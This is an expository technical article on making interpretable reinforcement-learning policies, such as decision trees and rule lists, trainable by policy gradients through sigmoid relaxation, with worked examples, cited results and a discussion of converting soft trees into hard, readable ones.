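# Differentiable Policies in Reinforcement Learning: Training Interpretable Trees, Rules and Programs by Gradient Descent

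## Why trees and rules cannot be trained directly by policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. It learns a policy, which determines how it chooses an action from the state it observes. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and a person who inspects its thousands or millions of numerical weights learns almost nothing about why it picks one action over another. A policy can instead be written as a decision tree, a list of rules or a short program, which a person can read line by line. Gradient-based training, which made neural policies successful, does not work on these readable policies without modification, and researchers have studied ways to make it work.

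### States, returns and policy gradients

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the possible configurations of the environment), a set of actions, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode. It is usually discounted: a reward that arrives t steps into the episode counts only γᵗ times its face value, for some γ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

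J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ].

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) gives an example in which an agent moves on a two-by-two grid. The state is the pair of coordinates (x, y) of the agent's cell, each either 0.5 or 1.5, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The agent receives a reward only for actions taken in the bottom-right cell, the goal, and stays there once it arrives. If the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, an agent that starts in the top-left cell and reaches the goal in two moves has a return of about 98. An agent that starts in the same cell and always moves down never leaves the left column, so its return is 0.

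Policy-gradient methods apply to policies that have adjustable parameters θ and that assign each action a probability. The method runs the policy, records what happened, and estimates from the record how the expected return changes with θ:

∇J(θ) ≈ average over sampled episodes of Σₜ Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here the advantage Âₜ estimates how much better the action at step t turned out than the policy's usual performance from that state. A step along this gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. The formula does not require the derivative of the environment, whose dynamics the agent does not know. It does require the derivative of the policy's log-probabilities, which is a problem for trees.

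Estimating the advantage takes a second model, the critic, which predicts the expected return from each state. The policy is then called the actor. The critic is used only during training, so it can be an ordinary neural network without making the policy harder to read, as Vos and Verwer (2024) point out in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) pair a tree actor with a neural critic for the same reason in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, and *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) still uses this pairing.

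Much of the work on tree policies uses an actor-critic algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then adjusts the policy to raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower that of the others. It clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, typically to the range 0.8 to 1.2, so that moving the ratio further in one update does not improve the objective.

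### Readable policies for one small task

The four-cell grid is simple enough to show the main forms of readable policy side by side. Each policy in the table reaches the goal from every cell in the fewest possible moves. Any action is acceptable in the goal cell.

| Form | What it consists of | A policy for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree | Tests that compare one feature with one threshold, and leaves that hold actions | Is x ≤ 1? If yes, right. If no, down. |
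| Oblique tree | Tests that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold | Is x + y > 2.5? If yes, down. If no, right. |
| Rule list | Tests in a fixed order, of which the first to succeed settles the action | If x > 1, down. Otherwise, if y > 1, down. Otherwise, right. |
| Logic rule | Conditions on objects and the relations between them | Move right if the goal is in a column to the agent's right. Move down if the goal is in the agent's column. |
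| If-else program | Branches and arithmetic in a small programming language | if goal_x − x > 0 then right else down |

The first entry is the tree that Kohler and colleagues give as an optimal policy of depth 1, meaning it has a single test. The oblique tree is more general. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) writes its test as w·s + b > 0, where w holds one weight per feature. The test is axis-aligned when all the weights but one are zero. Oblique tests let a small tree draw slanted boundaries, but they are harder to understand because they mix several quantities. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) defines a rule list as a tree in which the "true" branch of every test leads straight to a leaf. Unlike all of these, the logic rule uses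 no coordinates, so it would work unchanged on a grid of a hundred columns with the goal in the bottom-right corner, where the tree would need a new threshold.

People want tree and rule policies because they can trace a decision, check the policy before deployment, and edit it. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) gives the example of a tree for credit applications. It first tests whether the customer already has a loan with the bank, then whether the balance is below 10,354.5, then whether the customer is older than 26.5. Anyone who is refused can find the exact test responsible. In *A survey on interpretable reinforcement learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024) stress that engineers can inspect a transparent policy before deployment and see whether its decisions rest on meaningful relations or on accidental features of the training environment. *Interpretable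 and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explicitly aims to make policies editable. Using a tree does not guarantee these benefits, however. Glanois and colleagues note that a person cannot follow an extremely deep tree, but may well be able to follow a neural network with only a few hidden units.

### Where the derivative disappears

Standard algorithms such as CART build decision trees without gradients. CART repeatedly splits a fixed set of examples with known answers, choosing the split that looks best at each step. In reinforcement learning, the agent has no known answers to learn from, and it generates its own data, which change as the policy improves. Silva and colleagues describe earlier attempts that re-learned the whole tree from scratch on each new batch, which they consider inefficient and not guaranteed to converge. Small, repeated corrections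 to an existing policy suit the problem much better, and policy gradients can make them if the policy has useful derivatives.

To see which derivatives a tree has, it helps to write the tree as arithmetic. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023), in *GradTree*, express a classification tree as a sum over its leaves. For a policy whose leaves hold action probabilities, the same sum is

π(a | s) = Σ over leaves ℓ of p_ℓ(a) · [s reaches ℓ],

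where p_ℓ(a) is the probability of action a in leaf ℓ. The bracket is 1 if the state ends up in that leaf and 0 if it does not. It is itself a product with one factor for each test on the way down, and each factor is a step function: 1 if the state passes the test in the required direction, 0 otherwise. A tree in this form has three sorts of parameter, and gradient descent treats them very differently.

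Ordinary policy gradient can train the leaf probabilities. The derivative of π(a | s) with respect to p_ℓ(a) is 1 when s reaches leaf ℓ and 0 otherwise, so each sampled state updates the leaf it reaches. A tree with fixed tests can therefore learn its actions this way. Vos and Verwer cite 2020 work by Likmeta and colleagues that does this with tests supplied by experts. The restriction is severe, since someone must already know where the important boundaries in the state space lie.

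As the threshold of a hard test varies, however, the test's output changes only at a single jump. Its derivative with respect to the threshold is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Because the test enters the policy as a factor in a product, the policy's derivative with respect to that threshold is also zero away from the jump, however deep the tree is and whatever its leaves contain.

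The choice of feature has no derivative at all, because a test refers to feature 2 or to feature 3 and nothing lies in between. Treating the index as a real number and adjusting it gradually would make no sense, since the numbering is arbitrary and feature 2 is no closer to feature 3 than to feature 7. An oblique tree avoids this problem because its weights are real numbers and can shift gradually from one feature to another, but each of its tests is still a step function, flat on either side of the threshold. Panda and colleagues make the same observation about trees with a predictor in each leaf, where selecting a single leaf for each input yields flat gradients.

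Discontinuity also makes trees hard to improve in small steps by any method. Vos and Verwer observe that changing one decision node can drastically alter the tree's predictions, because every redirected state enters a different subtree. Marton, Grams and colleagues report the same problem during training, where changing a split near the root can send previously seen states down entirely new paths.

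### A one-step example

The effect of a flat step on the policy-gradient estimate is easiest to see when an episode has only one decision. Suppose the state s is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and there are two actions, A and B. Action A earns a reward of 1 when s exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while action B earns 1 when s is at most 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The policy is a tree with one test, which chooses A when s exceeds a threshold t and B otherwise.

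The agent goes wrong only when s falls between t and 0.5, which happens with probability |t − 0.5|. The expected reward is therefore

J(t) = 1 − |t − 0.5|.

At t = 0.3 it equals 0.8, and it rises with slope 1 until its maximum at t = 0.5. Any method that could compute this slope would solve the problem at once.

The policy-gradient estimate gives no information about how to move the threshold t. Suppose t = 0.3 and the sampled state is 0.4. The policy chooses A, which is wrong, with probability 1, and would still do so if t were 0.31. The derivative of the log-probability is therefore zero, so the sample contributes its advantage multiplied by zero. A sample at 0.7, where A is right, also contributes zero. The derivative is undefined at a state of exactly 0.3, but such a state has probability zero. Neither more samples nor a better critic would help, because every advantage is still multiplied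 by zero.

The slope of J comes entirely from the boundary. When t moves from 0.3 to 0.31, the action changes only for states between those values. These are one per cent of all states, and each switches from the wrong action to the right one, so the expected reward rises by 0.01. In general, the true derivative is the reward for B at s = t minus the reward for A at s = t, which is +1 when t is below 0.5 and −1 when it is above. The usual derivation of the policy gradient swaps the order of averaging over samples and differentiating. This is valid for a smooth policy, but for a hard threshold it omits the contribution of the jump, which is the entire derivative in this example.

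Making the leaves random does not fix the zero gradient estimate for t. If each leaf chooses its preferred action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the expected reward becomes 0.9 − 0.8 |t − 0.5|. This still depends on t, but the gradient estimate for t is still zero on every sample. The randomness does let the leaves learn. With t stuck at 0.3, the lower leaf settles on B, which is always right there, and the upper leaf settles on A, which is right for five-sevenths of the states that reach it. Training appears to work until the expected reward reaches 0.8, but further experience does not raise it any higher.

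The four-cell grid is a harder case than the one-step example, where the expected return has a nonzero slope but the estimator misses it. In the grid, x is only ever 0.5 or 1.5, so the tree "if x ≤ v then right, else down" produces the same behaviour and the same return for every v from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1.5. If v is below 0.5, the agent always moves down and never reaches the goal from the left column. If v is 1.5 or more, it always moves right and never reaches the goal from the top row. The expected return is therefore constant in v except for jumps at 0.5 and 1.5, and even a perfect estimate of its slope would be zero away from those jumps.

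### How general the difficulty is

Kohler and colleagues study only trees and extend their conclusions to oblique trees and short programs. They justify this with a conjecture, which they attribute to Glanois and colleagues, that all interpretable policies are equally hard to train because they are by nature non-differentiable.

Glanois and colleagues make a more limited claim in their survey. They relate direct search among interpretable policies to discrete optimisation, where the objective is not differentiable and the search is very difficult, but they do not claim that all forms of policy are equally hard. They add that the task is difficult because a policy must both perform well and stay readable, and these aims may conflict as problems grow. They also describe readable policies that gradients can train without any special device, including a polynomial that controls traffic lights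 and "fuzzy" rules, whose conditions hold to a degree that varies smoothly with the state. The obstacle therefore comes from the hard tests and discrete choices in trees, rule lists, logic rules and if-else programs, and other kinds of readable policy can avoid it. Trees can also be hard to train for other reasons. The method that Kohler and colleagues tested builds a tree through extra information-gathering actions and needs no derivative of a hard test, yet it usually failed to find the optimal tree for the four-cell grid, which they attribute mainly to partial observability.

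Researchers have found several ways around the missing derivative. One replaces each hard test with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, and converts the trained tree into a hard one afterwards. Straight-through estimators use the hard tree to choose actions and the gradient of a smooth substitute to update it. Panda and colleagues build a neural network that computes an oblique tree exactly. For logic rules and programs, relaxations put adjustable weights on candidate rules or program fragments instead of making a single discrete choice. Other methods never differentiate through the hard tree. Distillation trains a tree to imitate a finished neural network, while Vos and Verwer refit a regression tree for each batch to targets computed from the policy gradient.

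## Replacing hard tests with sigmoids: soft decision trees as policies

A soft decision tree branches like an ordinary tree, but each test is a smooth function of the state, so every threshold and feature weight has a useful derivative. Suárez and Lutsko (1999), in *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*, developed the model for fixed data sets. They grew a hard tree with CART, made its tests smooth, and then adjusted all the tests together with a rule similar to backpropagation. Silva and colleagues brought the model into online reinforcement learning, where the tree itself is the policy. They fixed the tree's shape in advance instead of growing it with CART, and trained its tests and leaves with PPO. More recently, *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) applied the model to heating.

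### From a state to an action

Each test in a soft tree computes

μ(s) = σ(k(w·s − t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight per feature, t is the threshold and k is the steepness. The test gives its "true" branch a weight μ between 0 and 1, and its "false" branch gets 1 − μ. When w·s equals t, both branches get 0.5. With k = 10, the true branch gets 0.88 if w·s is 0.2 above the threshold and 0.993 if it is 0.5 above. *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression* (Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko, 2001) describes softening the test as broadening the threshold into a band. States inside the band give substantial weight to both branches, and states outside it go almost entirely to one. The width of the band is proportional to 1/k, so the sigmoid approaches a hard step as k grows.

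Doubling w and t has the same effect as doubling the steepness k, so a test can become sharper during training even if k is fixed. Silva and colleagues train k as well.

The weight of a leaf is the product of the branch weights on the path to it. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the policy is the weighted sum of these leaf distributions. This is the same sum over leaves as for a hard tree, except that a product of sigmoid values replaces the bracket that was either 0 or 1. Take a tree with root test μ₁, a second test μ₂ on the root's true branch and a third test μ₃ on its false branch. Its policy is

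π(a | s) = μ₁μ₂ p₁(a) + μ₁(1 − μ₂) p₂(a) + (1 − μ₁)μ₃ p₃(a) + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₃) p₄(a).

The four leaf weights always add up to 1. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has μ₁(1 − μ₁) in the second term, which is a misprint because the weights would then not add up to 1. If the three tests give 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for some state, the leaf weights are 0.48, 0.32, 0.06 and 0.14. If the leaves choose "left" with probabilities 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the policy chooses "left" with probability 0.49.

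Some implementations combine the leaves differently. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* averages their unnormalised scores, or logits, and then converts the average into probabilities. Suppose there are two actions and two equally weighted leaves, with log-odds of 4 and −1 for "left". Averaging the leaves' probabilities gives "left" a probability of 0.63, whereas averaging their logits gives 0.82. A confident leaf thus has more influence when the tree averages logits. The formulas below average probabilities, as Silva and colleagues do.

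### The gradients for one test and two leaves

The smallest soft tree has one test and two leaves, with action probabilities p_T(a) on the true side and p_F(a) on the false side:

π(a | s) = μ p_T(a) + (1 − μ) p_F(a).

The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the chain rule gives

- for the leaves, ∂π/∂p_T(a) = μ and ∂π/∂p_F(a) = 1 − μ
- for the threshold, ∂π/∂t = −k μ(1 − μ) [p_T(a) − p_F(a)]
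- for the weight of feature j, ∂π/∂w_j = k μ(1 − μ) [p_T(a) − p_F(a)] s_j
- for the steepness, ∂π/∂k = μ(1 − μ) [p_T(a) − p_F(a)] (w·s − t).

Silva and colleagues print the second and third of these derivatives with the action symbol a in place of the steepness. Dividing each derivative by π(a | s) and multiplying by the advantage gives the policy gradient.

Unlike in a hard tree, every state now helps train both leaves. The factor μ(1 − μ) peaks at 1/4 at the threshold and shrinks on both sides, so mainly the states inside the band shift the threshold. The factor p_T(a) − p_F(a) is zero when both leaves give action a the same probability, because shifting the threshold would then leave that probability unchanged. The same two factors scale the gradient for the feature weights, so the choice of feature can be trained too.

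In a larger tree, the derivative for a test has one more factor, the weight with which the state reaches that test. The action probabilities computed by the two subtrees below the test replace the two leaf probabilities. Medina-Chico and colleagues derive the same product for regression trees. The extra factor means that deep tests train slowly at first. If every test initially outputs 0.5, a test four levels below the root gets a sixteenth of the gradient it would get at the root, other things being equal.

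### The one-step example with a soft test

In the earlier one-step example, a hard threshold at 0.3 earned 0.8 and received no gradient. Now let the policy choose A, the right action above 0.5, with probability σ(k(s − t)). Raising t makes A less likely in every state. This lowers the expected reward by kμ(1 − μ) per unit of t in states above 0.5 and raises it by the same expression in states below. Averaging over all states gives

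dJ/dt = 2σ(k(0.5 − t)) − σ(k(1 − t)) − σ(−kt).

The table evaluates this at t = 0.3. "Mean square" refers to the gradient from a single state, averaged over the choice of action. The last column gives the number of sampled states needed to estimate the slope with a standard error of 10 per cent.

| Steepness k | Expected reward | Slope dJ/dt | Mean square of per-state gradient | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
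| 2 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.20 | about 12,000 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.66 | about 220 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 8.33 | about 730 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 167 | about 16,600 |

At k = 50 the slope already matches the hard policy's slope of exactly 1. For steep tests the mean square grows as k/6, because the number of states in the band falls as 1/k while the square of each state's contribution grows as k². When a test is very steep, most states therefore contribute nothing and a few contribute a very large amount. Sampling the action, as PPO does, adds noise, and the mean square then grows as about k/2 even with exact advantages.

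A very gentle test is also hard to train. At k = 2, the policy is so close to random everywhere that moving the threshold hardly changes the reward. In this example, a steepness of about 13 needs the fewest samples. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reports that steep, low-temperature sigmoids cause numerical problems for gradient methods in practice because they are nearly discrete. It gives a temperature of 0.01, or a steepness of 100, as an example of a value low enough that the tree can be converted into a hard one.

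Training also tends to make the test steeper. With the threshold at its best position, 0.5, the expected reward is 0.86 for k = 10 and 0.97 for k = 50, because a less steep test makes more random mistakes near the boundary. If k or the weights can grow, policy gradient will increase them, and its estimates will become noisier as the policy improves.

### A soft tree as an average over perturbed hard trees

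A soft test gives the same action probabilities as a hard test with random noise added to its threshold. The noise ε follows a logistic distribution with scale 1/k, which is bell-shaped and centered on zero. The hard test s > t + ε passes when ε is less than s − t. This happens with probability σ(k(s − t)), which is the soft test's value. With k = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18.

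*Learning with Algorithmic Supervision via Continuous Relaxations* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2021) uses this equivalence to make if-else statements differentiable, and shows that it holds exactly for nested conditions. A decision tree is a set of nested conditions, so if each test gets its own independent noise, the probability that a state reaches a leaf is the product of the sigmoid values on the path. A soft tree's action probabilities are therefore the average over many hard trees that have the same weights and leaves but randomly shifted thresholds. The equivalence fails for trees that mix logits, because they don't compute the average of the hard trees' probabilities.

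Different noise distributions give different smooth tests. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives a soft comparison from Gaussian noise in the same way, and the Gaussian cumulative distribution function replaces the logistic sigmoid. Petersen and colleagues prefer logistic noise because its heavier tails leave a larger gradient when the compared values are far apart.

In the one-step example, the soft policy's slope is the hard policy's slope averaged over the noise. The hard policy's slope is 1 for thresholds between 0 and 0.5 and −1 for thresholds between 0.5 and 1. With t = 0.3 and k = 10, the perturbed threshold falls in the first range with probability 0.833 and in the second with probability 0.118, so the average slope is 0.833 − 0.118 = 0.715, as in the table.

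In tasks with several steps, a soft policy draws new noise for every decision, and its return can differ greatly from that of any single hard tree. In the four-cell grid, the hard tree "if x ≤ v then right, else down" with v = 0.4 never reaches the goal from the bottom-left cell, so its return there is 0. The soft version with k = 10 moves right with probability 0.27 at each step, so the agent soon reaches the goal and its expected return is about 96.

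More general work on policy gradients has studied training with noise and deploying without it. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) identifies a noise level at which the number of samples needed to find a good deterministic policy grows only polynomially, but describes this level as impractical. In experiments with linear policies, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found much higher variance when noise entered at every step than when it was drawn once per episode. A soft tree's noise also enters at every step, so training one may have the same high variance, though these experiments did not involve trees.

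### Why Silva and colleagues chose policy gradient over Q-learning

Soft trees also work with Q-learning, the other main approach to reinforcement learning. Q-learning estimates the return that follows from each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. The tree's leaves hold these estimates instead of probabilities. After each step, training compares the estimate for the chosen action with the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, and adjusts the tree's parameters to reduce the difference.

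Silva and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task with four states in a row. States 1 and 4 end the episode, and the agent earns a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3, so it should move right in state 2 and left in state 3. Their tree has a single test on the state's number, with an ideal threshold of 2.5. They set the leaves to nearly optimal values (for policy gradient, each leaf picks the right action with probability 0.99) and calculated how each approach would move the threshold from every starting value.

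Learning can stall at a critical point, a threshold at which the total update over an episode is zero. Q-learning has five critical points, only one of which is at 2.5. Policy gradient has one for each starting state, at about 2.465 for state 2 and 2.535 for state 3, which average to 2.5. Silva and colleagues added up the updates along the range of thresholds to see what objective each method was in effect climbing. The policy gradient curve has a single peak, like the true value of the policy, while the Q-learning curve has extra peaks and valleys. The Q-learning update sums prediction errors weighted by derivatives, and these weighted errors can cancel at a threshold that leads to poor actions.

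The small offset to 2.465 is harmless here, because that threshold still separates state 2 from state 3. With continuous states, an offset can reduce the reward. If the correct boundary in the one-step example were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the soft policy with k = 10 would do best at a threshold of 0.29, and a hard tree with that threshold would choose wrongly in 1 per cent of states.

The four-state result is a reason to be wary of Q-learning with soft trees, but it is weak evidence that policy gradient is safe. It concerns one threshold and one feature, with deterministic moves and leaves that are already correct. Silva and colleagues write that the results generalise to other leaf values, but they do not prove this, and they limit their conclusion to this case study.

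Policy gradient can stall on a soft tree even in a slightly more complicated task. Suppose A is right between 0.2 and 0.4 and again above 0.7 in the one-step example. A single hard test that chooses A above its threshold earns 0.7 with the threshold at 0.2, 0.8 with the threshold at 0.7, and less in between. With k = 50, policy gradient starting from a threshold of 0.3 moves down to 0.2 and stays there. With k = 5, the smoothing removes this inferior peak, and the threshold moves up to about 0.62. Raising k to 50 then moves it to 0.7. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* leaves open whether enough noise can eliminate local optima in general. It can in this example, but k has to rise later because the best threshold for the smoother policy differs from the best one for the hard policy.

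### Relaxed rule lists and the returns of soft policies

Sigmoid tests make a rule list differentiable in the same way. With rules numbered from the top, rule i has the weight

μᵢ (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂) … (1 − μᵢ₋₁),

which is the probability that rule i succeeds and all earlier ones fail. A default action takes the remaining weight. In the rule list for the four-cell grid, the rules x > 1 and y > 1 both lead to "down". With k = 4, in the top-left cell where x = 0.5 and y = 1.5, the first rule gets a weight of 0.12, the second 0.78 and the default 0.10. The relaxed list therefore moves down with probability 0.90, while the hard list always moves down.

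A rule's position in the list affects how fast it learns. If every test starts at 0.5, the first rule begins with a weight of 0.5 and the tenth with about 0.001. Rules near the bottom of a long list therefore get very little gradient until the rules above them become selective. In a balanced tree with 16 leaves whose tests also start at 0.5, each leaf begins with a weight of about 0.06.

Silva and colleagues trained soft trees, relaxed rule lists and neural networks with PPO on four tasks. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart (cart pole), landing a spacecraft (lunar lander), tracking wildfires with simulated drones, and fighting a small battle in the video game StarCraft II. The table gives average returns before any conversion to hard trees.

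| Task | Soft tree | Relaxed rule list | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 ± 10.5 | 84.5 ± 13.6 | 87.7 ± 21.3 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 ± 3.8 | −32.3 ± 4.8 | −86.7 ± 9.0 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 ± 1.1 | 11.3 ± 1.4 | 6.6 ± 1.2 |

The soft policies match or beat the neural network on every task, except that the rule list does slightly worse on lunar lander. However, the comparison favors the trees more than it appears to. Silva and colleagues tried several sizes of each model and reported the best, and on cart pole and lunar lander the best network had no hidden layers. It was therefore a linear model, which can represent little that a soft tree cannot.

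The lunar lander score probably reflects a limit of training more than of the model, because a soft tree of the same size can apparently represent a much better policy than the one PPO found. PPO's best soft tree had 32 leaves. In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) trained 32-leaf soft trees to imitate a hand-written controller, and these averaged a return of 191, though with a standard deviation of 144.

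### Cascading trees, which learn features first

Ding and colleagues' cascading decision tree is a soft tree with two stages. They noticed that the hand-written lunar lander controller first computes two intermediate quantities, a desired turn and a desired upward thrust, then uses them to choose an action. An ordinary tree for this controller has to repeat the same block of tests on several branches.

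A cascading tree avoids this repetition by using two trees in sequence, with all the leaves of the first sharing a single copy of the second. The first, a feature tree, applies sigmoid tests to the raw state. Its leaves hold formulas instead of actions, and each formula defines one intermediate feature as a weighted sum of the raw features. The second, a decision tree, applies its own sigmoid tests to the intermediate features, and its leaves hold action probabilities. The weight of a complete path is the product of the path weights in the two trees.

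Cascading trees save parameters by sharing intermediate features among tests. A soft tree with M tests on R features needs M × R weights. If all the tests use the same K intermediate features, they need M × K weights, plus K × R for the features themselves, which is fewer in total when K is less than MR/(M + R). This calculation somewhat overstates the saving, because each leaf of the feature tree has its own set of K formulas. Still, on lunar lander, a cascading tree with three levels in each stage and two intermediate features has 244 parameters, while a plain soft tree with six levels has 823. On cart pole, a cascading tree with two levels in each stage has 64 parameters, while a plain soft tree with four levels has 107.

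Ding and colleagues trained both kinds of tree with PPO on cart pole, lunar lander and mountain car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With similar numbers of parameters, the cascading trees learned faster and reached higher returns than the plain soft trees. They sometimes learned more slowly than neural networks with at least six times as many parameters. Each setting had only three runs. Results on mountain car were unstable, although some cascading trees ended up near-optimal.

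The cart pole policy shows how intermediate features can help a reader. A known hand-written solution pushes right when 3θ + θ′ is positive and left otherwise, where θ is the pole's angle and θ′ its angular velocity. Ding and colleagues converted one trained cascading tree to hard tests and found that both of its intermediate features depended mostly on θ and θ′, and that its decisions came close to this rule. They had to ignore the smaller weights on the cart's position and velocity to read it this way. They found the mountain car policy harder to interpret, though its features might be estimates of the car's past or future position.

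### Why a soft tree is hard to read

In the abstract of their 1999 paper, Suárez and Lutsko describe soft trees as "easily interpretable". Two years later, Medina-Chico and colleagues conceded that soft trees lose some interpretability because no single leaf is responsible for a prediction. Paleja and colleagues say that trees with soft tests are not interpretable at all.

A person reads a hard tree by following one path and ignoring the rest. In a soft tree, the most heavily weighted path can point to a different action from the one the whole policy rates most likely. In the four-leaf example above, the leaf with the largest weight, 0.48, gives "left" nine times the probability of "right", yet the policy as a whole gives "right" a slightly higher probability because the three lighter leaves together outweigh that leaf. A soft tree can also use leaves that no state could reach if the tests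 were hard. For example, no state satisfies both x > 0.6 and x ≤ 0.4, but with k = 10, a path that requires both still has a weight of 0.07 at x = 0.5.

Each test is also hard to read on its own because it mixes many features. The study of feature concentration mentioned above measures this with an effective number of features. It divides each absolute weight in a test by the sum of the absolute weights to get a share ρ, then computes 1/Σρ². The result is 1 if one feature has all the weight and equals the number of features if all have the same absolute weight. In ordinary soft trees trained with PPO, the effective number averaged 2.94 out of 4 features in cart pole and 9.46 out of 14 in a simplified Pac-Man game.

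*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* proposes a penalty on evenly spread weights as a remedy. The penalty lowered these averages to 1.62 and 1.96, and the policies still succeeded in every evaluation episode of the runs the paper reports in detail. The evidence is thin because each task used only two random seeds. The penalty also leaves the routing soft, so each state still reaches every leaf.

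Raising the steepness concentrates the weight on one leaf but does not reduce the number of features in a test. The soft tree with 32 leaves for lunar lander has 31 tests on eight features each. Including the leaves, it has 407 parameters, all of which can affect every action. Silva and colleagues therefore reduced each test to one feature and a hard threshold before showing the trees to participants in their user study. This barely lowered performance on cart pole but greatly lowered it on lunar lander.

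## Converting a soft tree into a readable one, and what is lost

Silva and colleagues convert the soft tree into a hard one after training. A test σ(k(w·s − t)) with positive steepness k goes through three changes, and the leaves through one:

1. Keep the feature j whose weight has the largest absolute value, and set all other weights to zero.
2. Divide the threshold by w_j, so that the test compares the raw feature with a number. If w_j is positive, the test becomes s_j > t/w_j. If w_j is negative, the division flips the inequality and the test becomes s_j < t/w_j.
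3. Make the steepness infinite, so that the test is either true or false.
4. In each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

Silva and colleagues' formula picks the largest signed weight. Paleja and colleagues describe the same procedure with absolute values, which makes more sense because in a test with weights −3 and 1, the signed version would keep the less influential feature. The largest-weight rule is still used, for example in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*.

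The hard tree has the same shape as the soft one, but some of its tests may have no effect on the action. In Silva and colleagues' converted cart-pole tree, two tests lead to the same action whatever their result. In their lunar-lander rule list, many rules never apply because earlier rules already cover every state that would satisfy them. Deleting these tests and rules shortens the policy without changing its behavior.

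The first, third and fourth changes each alter the policy differently. Together they produce the discretisation gap, the difference in return between the soft tree and the hard tree taken from it.

### Dropping all features but one

A node in a soft tree might test whether 2x + 1.5y > 1. The conversion drops y because x has the larger weight, then divides the threshold by 2, which gives x > 0.5. At the point (0.2, 0.6), the original sum is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so the original test is true. The converted test is false, so the state goes down the wrong branch.

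If x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two tests disagree in a third of all states, and in all of these the original test is true and the converted test is false. This is because setting y's weight to zero is equivalent to assuming that y is always zero, when it actually averages 0.5 and so adds an average of 0.75 to the sum. Subtracting 0.75 from the threshold before dividing would give x > 0.125, which disagrees with the original test in only 15 per cent of states. The standard conversion doesn't make this correction, so it works best when the features are centered on zero.

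The choice of feature also depends on the units. If y is measured in units twice as large, its values halve and its weight doubles to 3. The soft test still computes the same result, but the conversion now keeps y instead of x. The resulting test is y > 0.67 in the old units, and it disagrees with the original in half of all states.

A soft cart-pole tree that Marton and colleagues print shows how misleading weights can be. With p for the cart's position and θ for the pole's angle in radians, its root test is

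σ(−1.14p − 0.30p′ + 0.94θ + 0.11θ′ + 0.99).

The weights on position and angle are almost equal in size, but position can shift the sum by up to 2.7 and angle by only 0.2. This is because an episode ends when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the center or the pole tilts by more than about 0.21 radians. Position has the largest absolute weight, so the converted test is p < 0.87. Choosing the largest signed weight would give θ > −1.05, which is true in every state of the task.

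Multiplying each weight by the typical spread of its feature gives a fairer comparison, and standardising the features before training has the same effect. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* rescales the features in its classification experiments and warns that node weights cannot be interpreted without appropriate scaling.

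### Hard routing and single-action leaves

Even when a test already uses a single feature, hardening it changes the policy, sometimes for the better. In the one-step example, with the threshold at 0.5 and k = 10, hardening the test raises the expected reward from 0.86 to 1 because the policy stops making random mistakes near the boundary. Removing randomness at deployment is also normal practice for neural policies. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a stochastic policy and deploying its most likely action as a common setting in deep reinforcement learning and language-model training.

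However, the hard tree does not always choose the soft tree's most likely action. Suppose a tree has one test and three actions. Its true leaf gives "right" a probability of 0.55 and "do nothing" 0.45, and its false leaf gives "left" 0.55 and "do nothing" 0.45. At the threshold, the soft tree chooses "do nothing" with probability 0.45 and "left" and "right" with probability 0.275 each. "Do nothing" is its most likely action whenever the test's output is between 0.18 and 0.82. The hard tree never chooses "do nothing", because that action comes second in both leaves.

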